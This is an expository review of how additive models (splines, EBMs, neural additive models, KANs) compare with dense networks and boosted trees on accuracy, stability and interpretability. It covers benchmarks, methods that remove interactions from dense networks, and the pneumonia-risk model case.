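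Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, varied only the seed. Their networks predicted the air pressure at points on a wing section from the speed, the angle of the wing and the position of the point. They trained one KAN design with 468 seeds and one dense design with about 300. The dense networks all reached similar errors, while a few KAN seeds led to much larger errors.

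Finding a KAN design that trained at all was also difficult. Only 312 of 2,472 random combinations of settings converged, and most of the others failed because their gradients became extremely large. Part of the reason is probably that these KANs used Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 to 8 instead of splines. The slope of the degree-8 polynomial reaches 64 at the ends of its range, and computing the gradients multiplies such slopes from layer to layer. There is no comparable failure rate for dense networks, because Jaraiz and colleagues took the settings of their main dense network from an earlier study that had already tuned them.

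### Structure, activation or size

In the aerodynamics study, the KAN had 6,875 parameters and the dense network had 725,249, so the comparison between seeds does not show that the KAN form itself causes the instability. In the Life experiments, increasing the width alone made success frequent instead of rare, so a large dense network could be more reliable than a small KAN because of its size. Jaraiz and colleagues did train dense networks of about the KAN's size, but they compared only their accuracy and did not repeat the seed test.

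The Life experiments better separate the effect of the activation function from that of network size. Ahmed and Davis also trained ReLU networks of twice the minimal width, and 5 of 16 succeeded at the most favourable proportions of live cells. Learning the activation's slope for negative inputs raised the success rate far more than doubling the width did, and it added only three parameters. Neither change affects whether the network can represent the rule, since the minimal ReLU network already can.

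Additive structure makes an average over many runs as readable as a single run, but it does not make the runs agree. Runs are guaranteed to agree only when training adjusts just the heights of fixed functions, whether or not the model is additive. For example, a spline model with surfaces for chosen pairs of inputs has the same bowl-shaped loss if its bumps and smoothing are fixed.

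## Accuracy on real data

Nobody knows the true function behind real data such as hospital records or house sales, so researchers can only compare models' errors on examples withheld from training. They can tell exactly what a model has missed only when the target has a known formula. Which model does better on real data depends on the datasets, how well the researchers tune each model, and whether the "additive" models include functions of pairs of inputs.

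### What 143 published comparisons add up to

Doohan and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers that had tested a generalised additive model and a neural network on the same real data. They found 143 papers covering 430 datasets, nearly half of them from environmental and agricultural science. The papers' authors judged the network better on 27% of the datasets, the additive model better on 19%, and the two tied on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because the paper was mainly about a third method.

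Doohan and colleagues therefore compared the reported scores directly. For each dataset, they took the logarithm of the additive model's loss divided by the network's loss, so a positive number favours the network. The loss was the root mean squared error (RMSE), 1 − R² or 1 − AUC, depending on what the paper reported. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which gives each paper its own offset because datasets from the same paper tend to produce similar results. These are some of its estimates, with standard errors in brackets and asterisks for statistical significance:

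| Term | RMSE | 1 − AUC | 1 − R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.11 (0.28) | −1.84 (1.61) | −0.70 (1.11) |
| 350 to 2,800 examples | 0.33 (0.33) | 3.59 (0.27)* | 0.52 (0.59) |
| More than 2,800 examples | 0.86 (0.44) | 2.76 (0.24)* | 1.03 (1.34) |
| The same, change per year | −0.06 (0.04) | −0.29 (0.05)* | −0.07 (0.12) |
| More than 10 inputs | 0.35 (0.34) | 2.19 (0.70)* | 0.50 (0.82) |
| The same, change per year | −0.03 (0.04) | −0.25 (0.09)* | −0.06 (0.08) |

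More data and more inputs favoured networks on all three measures, but the effects were significant only for AUC. The effects are estimated for 2011, the middle of the period, relative to datasets with at most 350 examples or at most five inputs. Both shrank over time and, at the estimated rates, would have reached zero around 2020. Doohan and colleagues found no significant differences in recent years.

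The AUC effects are suspiciously large. An estimate of 2.76 means that the ratio of the additive model's loss to the network's was about 16 (e^2.76) times as high on large datasets as on small ones. For example, an additive model with a quarter of the network's loss on small datasets would have four times the network's loss on large ones. The estimate comes from only 37 papers, and 97% of the unexplained variation is between papers. Differences in how research teams worked, such as how much they tuned their networks, could therefore account for much of the effect. When Doohan and colleagues left out datasets with missing information, the narrowing over time was no longer significant for either size or number of inputs.

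They conclude that neither kind of model is consistently better, which is a weaker claim than that the two are equally accurate. The 95% interval around the RMSE baseline runs from about −0.44 to 0.66 on a log scale, so the additive model's error could be 36% lower than the network's or 93% higher. The baseline also describes only one kind of study, an engineering or computer science paper from 2011 with a small dataset, few inputs and a network of at most six parameters. A plot of the raw log ratios, which are centred around zero but vary widely, is better evidence for the overall conclusion.

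The networks in these papers were also very small. For the 35% of datasets with enough detail to count the parameters, the median count was 21, excluding the input layer. Where the papers gave the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had just one. The review compares additive models with the networks that applied scientists have typically used, which may be much less accurate than a large, well-tuned network.

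Selective reporting could distort the results further. Doohan and colleagues mention computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that publication bias often exaggerates the gap between interpretable and complex models, but they do not test for such bias. Their review excludes preprints and dissertations, where unremarkable results may be more common. The bias could also favor either kind of model, because researchers have a reason to leave out datasets on which the model they are promoting did worse. These omissions could cancel out in the average while making the differences in individual comparisons look larger than they are.

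When a paper tried several versions of a model, Doohan and colleagues recorded the best version of each kind, which may also have biased the comparison. If a paper tried ten networks and one additive model on the same test data, the networks had ten chances to get a lucky score. Few papers described their tuning well enough to correct for this.

### How much of the accuracy comes from pairs

A benchmark avoids some of these problems because one team trains all the models under the same rules. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They used 68,500 training runs to search for good settings. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

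This conclusion does not by itself show that single-input curves are enough, because researchers often use the name "generalised additive model" for models with pair terms too. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, an earlier study by largely the same group, compared five models under this heading:

| Model | What its functions take as input |
|---|---|
| Splines | single inputs |
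| Neural additive model | single inputs |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | single inputs and ten pairs |
| GAMI-Net | single inputs and selected pairs |
| Enhanced explainable neural network | weighted sums of all inputs |

Only the first two are strictly additive. If a model with pairwise interactions matches a dense network on a dataset, then interactions among three or more inputs add little on that dataset, though the pairwise ones may still add a lot.

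The results that Yang and colleagues reported for GAMI-Net show how much this can vary. These are average errors on four small regression datasets, and lower is better:

| Dataset | Splines | GAMI-Net | EBM | Dense network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| era | 1.568 | 1.566 | 1.566 | 1.583 | 1.573 | 1.596 |
| treasury | 0.211 | 0.219 | 0.251 | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.249 |
| no2 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.468 | 0.520 | 0.469 | 0.491 |
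| sensory | 0.792 | 0.734 | 0.705 | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.821 |

On the era data, the errors of all six models are within 0.03 of one another, which is less than the typical variation between repetitions. On the treasury data, the splines have the lowest error. On the sensory data, the splines do worse than the dense network, while GAMI-Net and the EBM do slightly better than it. A likely reason is that GAMI-Net and the EBM include terms for pairs of features, although the models also differ in how they fit their curves. Yang and colleagues developed GAMI-Net and ran these tests, but it is not clearly the most accurate model on any of the four datasets.

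Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 yes-or-no tasks, allowing each method up to 50 attempts to find good settings. In regression, EBMs again led, with the best average rank. Symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN (an additive model whose curves come from neural networks) and polynomial regression formed the next group, and linear models were near the bottom. However, the difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not significant when Billa and colleagues compared the scores themselves instead of the ranks.

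In a harder version of the test, the training data left out a quarter of the range of outcomes, as if a model trained on cheap and mid-priced houses had to predict the prices of expensive ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN were still the top three.

On the yes-or-no tasks, EBMs had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to rank. Billa and colleagues tried to use a dataset's size, number of inputs and other properties to predict which method would do best. This worked for most pairs of methods in regression but hardly at all in classification. An analyst with a yes-or-no outcome therefore has little choice but to try several methods.

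Pairs probably explain part of the EBMs' lead over IGANN. When Mathias Kraus and colleagues introduced IGANN, they found that it could beat EBMs, especially on datasets that were small or had few inputs. Billa and colleagues attribute the different result to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow the EBMs any pairs. Their own benchmark includes no dense network or large collection of trees, so it shows which interpretable methods are most accurate, but not how much accuracy they lose compared with these models.

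Chang and colleagues compared three versions of their tree-based model, one with single inputs only, one with pairs and one without restrictions. On their first group of datasets, the version with pairs was slightly more accurate than the unrestricted models. They also tested six datasets with more than 500,000 examples each, and on two of these, Higgs and Year, the unrestricted model was substantially more accurate than every additive and pairwise model. They suggest that these two datasets contain important interactions among three or more inputs. A small dataset could contain such interactions too, but might have too few examples for any model to learn them.

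Additive models can be hard to interpret when a dataset has many inputs. Kishimoto and colleagues tested them on datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 inputs. The most accurate versions learned to select 500 inputs, which still leaves a reader with hundreds of curves. Versions limited to 50 inputs were less accurate than other additive models.

### Well-tuned networks and boosted trees

The strongest competitors of additive models are carefully tuned. *TabArena* (2025), by Erickson and colleagues, introduced a benchmark that its maintainers update as new models appear. According to *Position* (2026), it has 51 datasets: 30 with yes-or-no outcomes, 8 with more than two classes and 13 regression tasks. TabArena summarises the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for every one on which it loses.

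These were some of the ratings in June 2025:

| Model | Kind | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | dense network | 1349 | 1569 |
| TabM | dense network | 1455 | 1552 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1450 | 1532 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1475 | 1489 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1409 | 1446 |
| TabPFNv2 | foundation model | – | 1414 |

"Ensembled" means that the final prediction combines models with several different settings. The single tuned RealMLP network rates below all three kinds of boosted trees, while the RealMLP ensemble has the highest rating of all. Comparing an additive model with a single dense network could therefore lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with an ensemble.

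The leading ensembles have similar scores. RealMLP leads LightGBM by 37 points, so we would expect it to win on about 55% of datasets, but it took about 16 times as long to train and tune.

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without starting from random weights. TabPFNv2 came first on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but its weaker results on other datasets lowered its overall rating. TabICL, another foundation model, had a rating of 1388 with its default settings.

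EBMs were not among the 15 highest-rated entries, the lowest of which had a rating of 1349. We would therefore expect an EBM to beat the RealMLP ensemble on at most 22% of datasets. But Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so a large gap in rating can correspond to a modest gap in error. TabArena also reports how much lower the error would be, on average, if one switched to the best model for each dataset. This figure was 6.4% for the RealMLP ensemble and 9.8% for the single RealMLP network, which was rated 220 points lower.

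These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of additivity, because the models differ in their training methods and in how much they gain from ensembling. A more direct test is to measure accuracy while gradually removing the interactions from a single dense network.

### KANs on real data

KANs with hidden layers can represent interactions, so the question is whether their learned curves make them more accurate than dense networks with the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) pointed out in *KAN or MLP* that early comparisons had often matched neither. By their formulas, a KAN connection with cubic splines and five grid intervals has 11 trainable parameters and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, while a connection in a dense network has one parameter and takes two operations.

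They trained both kinds of network at many sizes and compared the best results for each number of parameters:

| Task | Better network |
|---|---|
| 8 standard machine learning datasets | dense on 6, KAN on 1, about equal on 1 |
| 8 image datasets | dense on all 8 |
| 2 audio datasets | dense on both |
| 2 text datasets | dense on 1, KAN slightly on 1 |
| 8 mathematical formulas | KAN on 7 |

When Yu and colleagues matched the networks by computation instead, the KAN lost its small advantage on the text dataset. It did better than the dense network on two of the formulas, worse on one and about equally well on the rest.

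When learned splines replaced their fixed activations, dense networks matched or beat KANs on every formula. On two of the standard datasets, where ordinary dense networks had done worse than KANs, the splines closed the gap. Results were similar whether each connection had its own spline or all the connections from a node shared one. The KAN's advantage on these tasks therefore came mostly from its flexible curves, not from their placement on the connections. The Game of Life experiments with learned activations support the same conclusion. On images, splines hardly improved the dense networks.

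The scores in this study are somewhat optimistic, because Yu and colleagues recorded each network's best test accuracy at any point in training. This favours whichever kind of network has more attempts. They tried more combinations of settings for KANs than for dense networks, so the bias probably does not explain why dense networks scored higher. A more serious limitation is that the study predates the better rules for setting KANs' starting weights that Rigas and colleagues found in 2025.

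In a newer comparison, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on 12 tabular datasets. KANs were more accurate on nine of them, and their average advantage over all 12 was 1.8 percentage points. Toledo and colleagues call this a medium effect and recommend KANs where accuracy matters more than saving computation.

However, the design used by Toledo and colleagues does not support a general advantage for KANs. They describe the two networks as having equivalent parameter complexity, but on the nine datasets with a single outcome they matched only the number of hidden units. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters on these datasets, for example 11,032 compared with 673 on data from an AIDS trial. On the mushroom data, the KAN took 629 seconds to train and the dense network took two. On the other three datasets,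 which had several outcomes to predict at once, the KANs had only four to five times as many parameters, and the dense network was more accurate on two. Toledo and colleagues also trained the networks for fewer rounds on these three datasets, so the smaller gap in size may not be why the dense network did better.

Toledo and colleagues also tuned neither model and used dropout only in the dense networks. Dropout randomly switches off some hidden units during training, in this case a fifth of them. It can prevent overfitting in a large network, but it may limit what one with only 16 units per layer can learn. On the car evaluation data, the dense network classified 70.1% of cases correctly and the KAN 71.9%. About 70% of the cars in this dataset belong to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would do almost as well. Neither network had learned much, so this is a poor test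 of which form is better.

The reported significance also applies mainly to the datasets tested. For the three datasets with several exclusive classes, Toledo and colleagues give a p-value of 0.001 from a Wilcoxon test. With only three pairs of results, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 0.25, so they must have counted repeated training runs as separate pairs. Their result indicates that new runs on the same datasets would probably come out the same way, but it is much weaker evidence about other datasets. If the two networks were equally good, one or the other would still win on at least nine of 12 datasets about 15% of the time.

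*Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports larger advantages for KANs, but on easier tasks. When trained to cube a number, the KAN had a mean squared error of 15, compared with 2,600 for the dense network. A function of one input has no interactions, so this task mainly tests how well each network fits a curve. On the Wine dataset, the KAN was 98.4% accurate and the dense network 96.3%, but the KAN used more than five times as much computation.

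Most evidence from real data, including Ni and colleagues' 2026 experiments with handwritten digits, still favours dense networks over additive models of matched size. There is less evidence for tabular data than for images, and a comparison on tabular data with matched sizes, careful tuning and current methods for setting starting weights could change this conclusion.

### Why tables suit additive models better than pixels and words do

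People usually choose to record a column in a table because it is informative by itself. Often the column already combines measurements that a dense network would otherwise have to learn to combine. Body mass index, for example, is weight divided by the square of height. If a medical table includes it, an additive model can represent any effect of it with a single curve.

Noise reduces the relative gain in accuracy from modeling interactions. Suppose that single-input effects account for 45% of the variance in an outcome, interactions for 5% and noise for 50%. If the total variance is 100, the best additive model has a mean squared error of 55 and the best unrestricted model has one of 50. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 7.4 and 7.1, a difference of about 5%. Without the noise, the unrestricted model would make no errors, and the additive model's typical error would be 2.2.

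A small dataset can cancel even this advantage because, as Stone's rates show, an unrestricted model may need far more examples to approach its best performance. Many tabular datasets are small: in the papers that Doohan and colleagues reviewed, the median number of examples was 1,400 and the median number of inputs was seven. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that fits this explanation. Simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets.

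A single pixel means little by itself. If two neighbouring pixels can each be light or dark, there is an edge between them when exactly one is light, which is the XOR function. When all four combinations are equally common, the brightness of one pixel gives no information about whether there is an edge. No additive classifier that uses only these two pixels can classify all four combinations correctly.

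Additive models also have trouble when objects change position. If a cat in a photograph moves ten pixels to the left, each pixel's curve receives the brightness of a different part of the cat or the background. An additive model can learn only that certain places tend to be lighter or darker when there is a cat, whereas a network that mixes its inputs can combine pixels into edges and edges into shapes. Individual pixels are more informative in collections such as MNIST, where the digits are centred and about the same size, than in ordinary photographs.

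Words, or the word fragments (tokens) that language models use, raise similar difficulties. If each input is the word at a given position, adding one word at the start of a sentence shifts all the others. Counting how often each word occurs avoids this but discards the order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so an additive model of word counts must give them the same prediction. Words also change one another's effects. In a review, "good" normally makes a positive verdict more likely, but after "not" it makes one less likely, and no increasing link function can remove this reversal.

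KANs can avoid these limits because their hidden layers combine inputs. Language models with KAN layers apply their curves to learned features instead of separate words. Yu and colleagues' results on images and text are therefore not a test of strictly additive models.

Some tables are more like images than medical records, because a single column may reveal little until a model combines it with others. This could be why the unrestricted model did so much better on the Higgs and Year data. The Higgs data describe particle collisions through measurements such as energies and angles, and physicists have to combine several of these to calculate a particle's mass. The Year data contain 90 audio features of songs, from which a model must predict the year of release.

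## Removing interactions from a dense network step by step

Researchers have gradually removed interactions from dense networks to isolate what a model loses by being additive. They have limited how many inputs any part of a network can combine, kept only a short list of interactions, and penalised interactions during training.

### Limiting the interaction order

In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) split a dense network into 20 blocks. Every block can receive all the inputs, but there are no connections between blocks after the first layer, and the network adds up their outputs. A block that uses only two inputs is therefore a pair function.

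To make the blocks give up inputs, each block has a gate for every input. Training pushes the gates towards 0 (closed) or 1 (open). If k is the number of open gates in a block, the loss includes the penalty

max{largest k − K, 0} + λ · (average k over the blocks in use),

where the modeller chooses the limit K. With K = 2 and three blocks that use 4, 2 and 1 inputs, the first term is 2 and the second is 7λ/3. The first term vanishes once every block respects the limit, while the second keeps favouring smaller blocks. Training then fixes the gates and continues without the penalty.

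The separate blocks are necessary because ordinary networks mix unrelated interactions. When Tsang and colleagues trained dense networks on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with standard weight penalties, most first-layer units kept the two pairs apart, but nearly all the relevant second-layer units combined them. Such a network can still compute the right sum, but nobody could find the two products by looking at its units.

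These are the typical errors on two standardised datasets:

| Model | California house prices | Bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.506 | 0.55 |
| NIT, K = 2 | 0.448 | 0.31 |
| NIT, K = 3 | 0.437 | 0.26 |
| NIT, K = 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Dense network | 0.445 | 0.22 |

Pairs were enough to match the dense network on the house prices, while each increase in K improved the results on the bicycle data. Tsang and colleagues did not train their own network with K = 1, so the first two rows still come from different types of model.

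### Keeping a short list of interactions

Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, choose the interactions before they build the final model:

1. Train an ordinary dense network.
2. Score how strongly each input affects its output, and keep the inputs above a threshold.
3. Score a pair only if enough of its members passed, a triple only if enough of its pairs passed, and so on. This avoids scoring all 2^d sets of inputs.
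4. Train a new model that adds up one small network for each set on the list.

The scores come from the network's outputs, not its derivatives, so they also work for ReLU networks. The mean squared errors below are for different limits on the size of the sets:

| Dataset | 1 input | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 5 | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
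| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Song year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |

On the house prices, the additive model does worse than the dense network by 0.095, and adding pairwise interactions recovers about 80% of that difference. On the energy data, the additive model is the most accurate and the dense network the least, which suggests overfitting. On the song data, the order is reversed. Enouen and Liu conclude that the song data contain important interactions among more than five inputs. The dense network's advantage may also arise because the selection missed some smaller interactions, or because the networks for the individual sets had layers of only 16, 12 and 8 units.

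The dense network probably failed to train properly on the bicycle data. Its error is three times that of the model with pairs, whereas the dense network of Tsang and colleagues was more accurate than every pairwise model on the same data.

*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a newer design that needs neither a trained dense network nor a list of candidates. The model adds up many components, each of which gives every input a weight. The weights in a component sum to 1, and lowering a setting called the temperature during training concentrates them on a few inputs. The model then drops weights below 0.01. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 inputs of which only a few matter, this model had an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.818 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.605 for a dense network. The dense network can represent the interactions in Madelon, but it did not find them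 among so many irrelevant inputs.

### Penalising the mixed difference

Both NIT and Enouen and Liu's method restrict which inputs can meet. Di Cecco leaves the dense network's structure alone and penalises its behaviour. The penalty uses Qᵢ(x, c), the mixed difference for two data points that swap input i. The loss is

average of (F(x) − y)² + λ · average of Qᵢ(x, c)².

The second average is over random pairs of data points and, at each step, four randomly chosen inputs. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. The penalty uses only the network's own outputs, so the swapped points don't need recorded answers.

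Take the small house at the edge of town as x and the large central house as c, and suppose the network predicts all four prices correctly. Swapping their sizes gives a large house at the edge and a small one in the centre, so

Q = 200 − 250 − 250 + 400 = 100.

Swapping their locations gives the same value. With λ = 0.1, this pair adds 0.1 × 100² = 1,000 to the loss even though the predictions are perfect. The best additive model has Q = 0, but its squared error is 625 for every house.

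If the four houses are equally common, the best compromise keeps a fraction 1/(1 + 4λ) of the interaction. With λ = 1, it keeps a fifth, so the premium for a large house is 90 at the edge and 110 in the centre, instead of 50 and 150. The squared error is 400.

### The price on California house prices

Di Cecco trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on 20,433 California districts, with eight inputs and prices in units of $100,000. Each result is an average over three seeds:

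| λ | Average Q² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 0.008. For California, an additive network of the same width has an error of about 0.44, which is about 0.07 more than the original dense network, so the penalty caused only about 11% of the increase that full additivity would cause. That is far less than the 49% in the four-house example, where removing 91% of the squared interaction leaves 30% of its original strength. Most of the interaction removed from the California network therefore contributed little to accuracy.

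Some of it probably concerned places without houses. For example, swapping the latitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles puts one point in the Pacific. A network's predictions there can change without affecting its error on real districts.

The error of 0.470 at the other end of the sweep overstates how much additivity itself raises the error. The additive network of the same width reaches 0.44, so about 0.03 of the total increase of 0.10 comes from the way the penalty enforces additivity. Additive networks with two hidden layers reach about 0.39, but they should be compared with a dense network with two hidden layers, which has an error of 0.282.

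Di Cecco compared several ways of fitting an additive model with that deeper network:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Dense network | 0.282 |
| Dense network with λ = 1 (nearly additive) | 0.328 |
| Boosted one-split trees | 0.338 |
| Shared network | 0.376 |
| Backfitting with small networks | 0.380 |
| Neural additive model | 0.388 |
| Penalised, then pruned | 0.395 |

For the last row, Di Cecco trained with a strong penalty, assigned each hidden unit to one input, cut its other connections and continued training. The shared network uses a single dense network g but evaluates it one input at a time, with all the others at their averages m:

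F(x) = g(m) + Σᵢ {g(m with xᵢ in place of mᵢ) − g(m)}.

This is additive for any weights of g. It may do better than separate networks because the curves can share learned features, as in the neural basis model, but Di Cecco did not test this explanation.

The neural additive model's error is 0.106 higher than the dense network's, while the boosted trees' error is only 0.056 higher. Nearly half of the neural additive model's disadvantage is therefore not due to additivity. The dense network is also not the best possible unrestricted model. On the same housing data, Enouen and Liu's tree-based model had an error of 0.222 with pairs and 0.175 with triples, so additivity could increase error by more than a comparison with dense networks suggests.

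When interactions improve accuracy, choosing λ for accuracy alone defeats its purpose of making the network more additive. An automatic search on the housing data chose a λ of about 0.06, which recovered much of the dense network's accuracy by giving up much of the additivity.

### When removing interactions improves accuracy

On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, the penalty made the network more accurate. The average error fell from 0.480 without it to 0.454 at λ = 3, and every λ tested between 0.3 and 3 lowered the error in all ten seeds. The result was much weaker on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples. With λ = 0.3, the error fell in eight of ten seeds, by an average of 0.8, compared with the dense network's error of about 64. If the penalty made no difference, eight or more seeds would favour it about 5% of the time. λ values of 3 and above increased the error. An earlier test with three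 seeds had shown a larger improvement, which Di Cecco now attributes partly to luck.

The improvement on wine probably came from reduced overfitting. The dataset's 11 inputs form 55 pairs and 165 triples, and the network can use any of them to fit noise. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, trained dense networks on 1,500 examples whose outcomes were pure noise, and the networks still learned interactions. Dropout reduced these interactions, especially the high-order ones. If dropout switches off each input with probability p, all k inputs in a product stay on with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, this probability is 1/2 for one input and 1/8 for three.

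Image networks show a similar link. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks until they fitted almost all of them. Interactions between parts of the image were 12% to 81% stronger for the mislabelled images than for the others, depending on the dataset. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports that medium- and high-order interactions first weaken during training, then grow as a network begins to overfit.

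Zhang, Li and colleagues also penalised squared mixed differences, six years before Di Cecco. They computed the differences by switching groups of hidden units, rather than inputs, on and off, so their penalty limits overfitting without making the network additive in its inputs. With a tenth of the usual training images, the best penalty strength raised one network's accuracy from 66.2% to 70.0%, but doubling that strength lowered accuracy to 64.3%. The penalty has to be strong enough to remove spurious interactions without removing real ones.

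Overfitted interactions explain less of the error on concrete. Boosted one-split trees had half the dense network's error (32 compared with 64), while a neural additive model had an error of 80. Interactions cannot explain the gap between the trees and the neural additive model, since neither has any. Di Cecco suggests that the strength of concrete changes abruptly at certain values of inputs such as curing time, which trees fit more easily than smooth networks do. A penalty on interactions would not correct a network's poor fit to such changes.

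The clearest gains were on two medical datasets with 768 and 303 patients. With λ = 1, the AUC rose from 0.812 to 0.838 for diabetes and from 0.895 to 0.924 for heart disease, while the penalty removed 99.7% of the interaction in the log-odds. Other ways of limiting overfitting, such as stopping training earlier, might have produced some of the improvement in AUC.

### Which interactions survive

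The penalty has a separate term for each input, so Di Cecco could track how strongly each input interacted with the rest during training. In one run on the housing data, longitude and latitude had the strongest interactions before the penalty began, and the interaction strength of each fell by a factor of more than 1,300. Average household occupancy had the weakest interactions at that point, but their strength fell only by a factor of six, so they were the strongest at the end.

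Across 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's interaction before the penalty and at the end averaged 0.25 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation), and individual runs ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. The first run on each dataset had suggested no relation, but Di Cecco revised that conclusion after adding more seeds.

This is a warning for anyone who trains a dense network, ranks its interactions by size and gives the largest ones to a pairwise model. Some of them may be interactions that the network could replace at little cost. However, the evidence is indirect:

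- Di Cecco measured the initial interactions after only 15 passes through the data, whereas Enouen and Liu score a fully trained network.
- The measurements are for single inputs, so they do not rank pairs.
- An interaction can survive without being useful. Occupancy has a few extreme values, which can dominate an average of squared differences.

One could test this directly by building one pairwise model from the initial ranking and another from the surviving interactions, then comparing their errors. The criticism applies less to FAST, the screening method for GA2Ms, because FAST scores each pair by how much the pair reduces an additive model's errors.

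### Letting context change a curve

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, start from the additive side. Their model gives each input several curves, called experts, instead of one. A gate looks at all the inputs and decides how to weight the curves:

contribution of input i = Σₖ rᵢₖ(x) · gᵢₖ(xᵢ),

where the weights rᵢₖ are positive and sum to 1. The prediction is a constant plus the contributions.

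For the four houses, size could have one curve that adds 50 for a large house and another that adds 150. The gate would put nearly all the weight on the first curve for houses at the edge of town and on the second for houses in the centre. Adding a constant of 200, and another 50 for a central location, gives almost exactly the right prices. A reader would see that being large adds between 50 and 150. The contribution is a weighted average of the two curves, so it stays in that range even for a house unlike any in the training data.

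A penalty on the distance between an input's curves controls how much context can matter. If the curves are identical, the gate has no effect and the model is additive. Xiong and colleagues measured additivity as the share of the variation in each contribution that the input itself accounts for, averaged over the inputs. On the California data, they found:

| Penalty | Additivity | Typical error |
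|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

As in Di Cecco's sweep, the first reductions in interaction raised the error only slightly, while the last ones raised it a lot. The fully additive version was slightly worse than an ordinary neural additive model, which had an error of 0.572. With a penalty of 0.1, the model was more accurate than a dense network (0.501) and the best pairwise model (0.476), and close to boosted trees (0.443).

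The additivity score can be too high when inputs are correlated. Longitude largely predicts latitude in California, so some of the variation attributed to longitude may come from latitude. Xiong and colleagues count one plot per input as the full explanation, whereas they count a plot for every pair in a pairwise model. But a band from 50 to 150 does not show which other input changes the premium, so finding that out still requires interaction plots.

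### Small networks and small tables

The penalty results come from a single author, Di Cecco, who used networks with 64 units per layer and datasets with at most 13 inputs. The penalty roughly tripled the training time. The other studies used larger datasets, but their networks were also small.

Tsang and colleagues also trained networks to tell images of cats from images of deer. With each block limited to 20 of the 3,072 pixel values, their network had the same AUC as a dense network, 0.860, while an additive model had 0.829. But dense networks are weak image classifiers, so this standard was easy to match. Zhang, Li and colleagues used stronger image networks but penalised interactions between hidden units, which can leave the interactions between pixels intact. None of these experiments shows how much of the interaction between the inputs of a large image or language model could be removed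 with as little loss of performance as in the California data.

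## What single-variable parts reveal about a model

A strictly additive model gives each input one curve instead of a band of curves, so a reader never has to ask which other input changes an effect. This is the main reason people accept its lower accuracy on data with interactions. The argument for its interpretability runs as follows:

1. Each part of the model depends on one input.
2. A person can read a curve.
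3. The curves, with the constant and the link function, are the whole model.
4. Therefore, a person who reads the curves understands the model.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known support for this argument comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

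The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. But a model that relied on this pattern could have recommended sending asthmatic patients home. The project team knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but rejected them because they could not find out what similar patterns the networks had learned. They used logistic regression instead.

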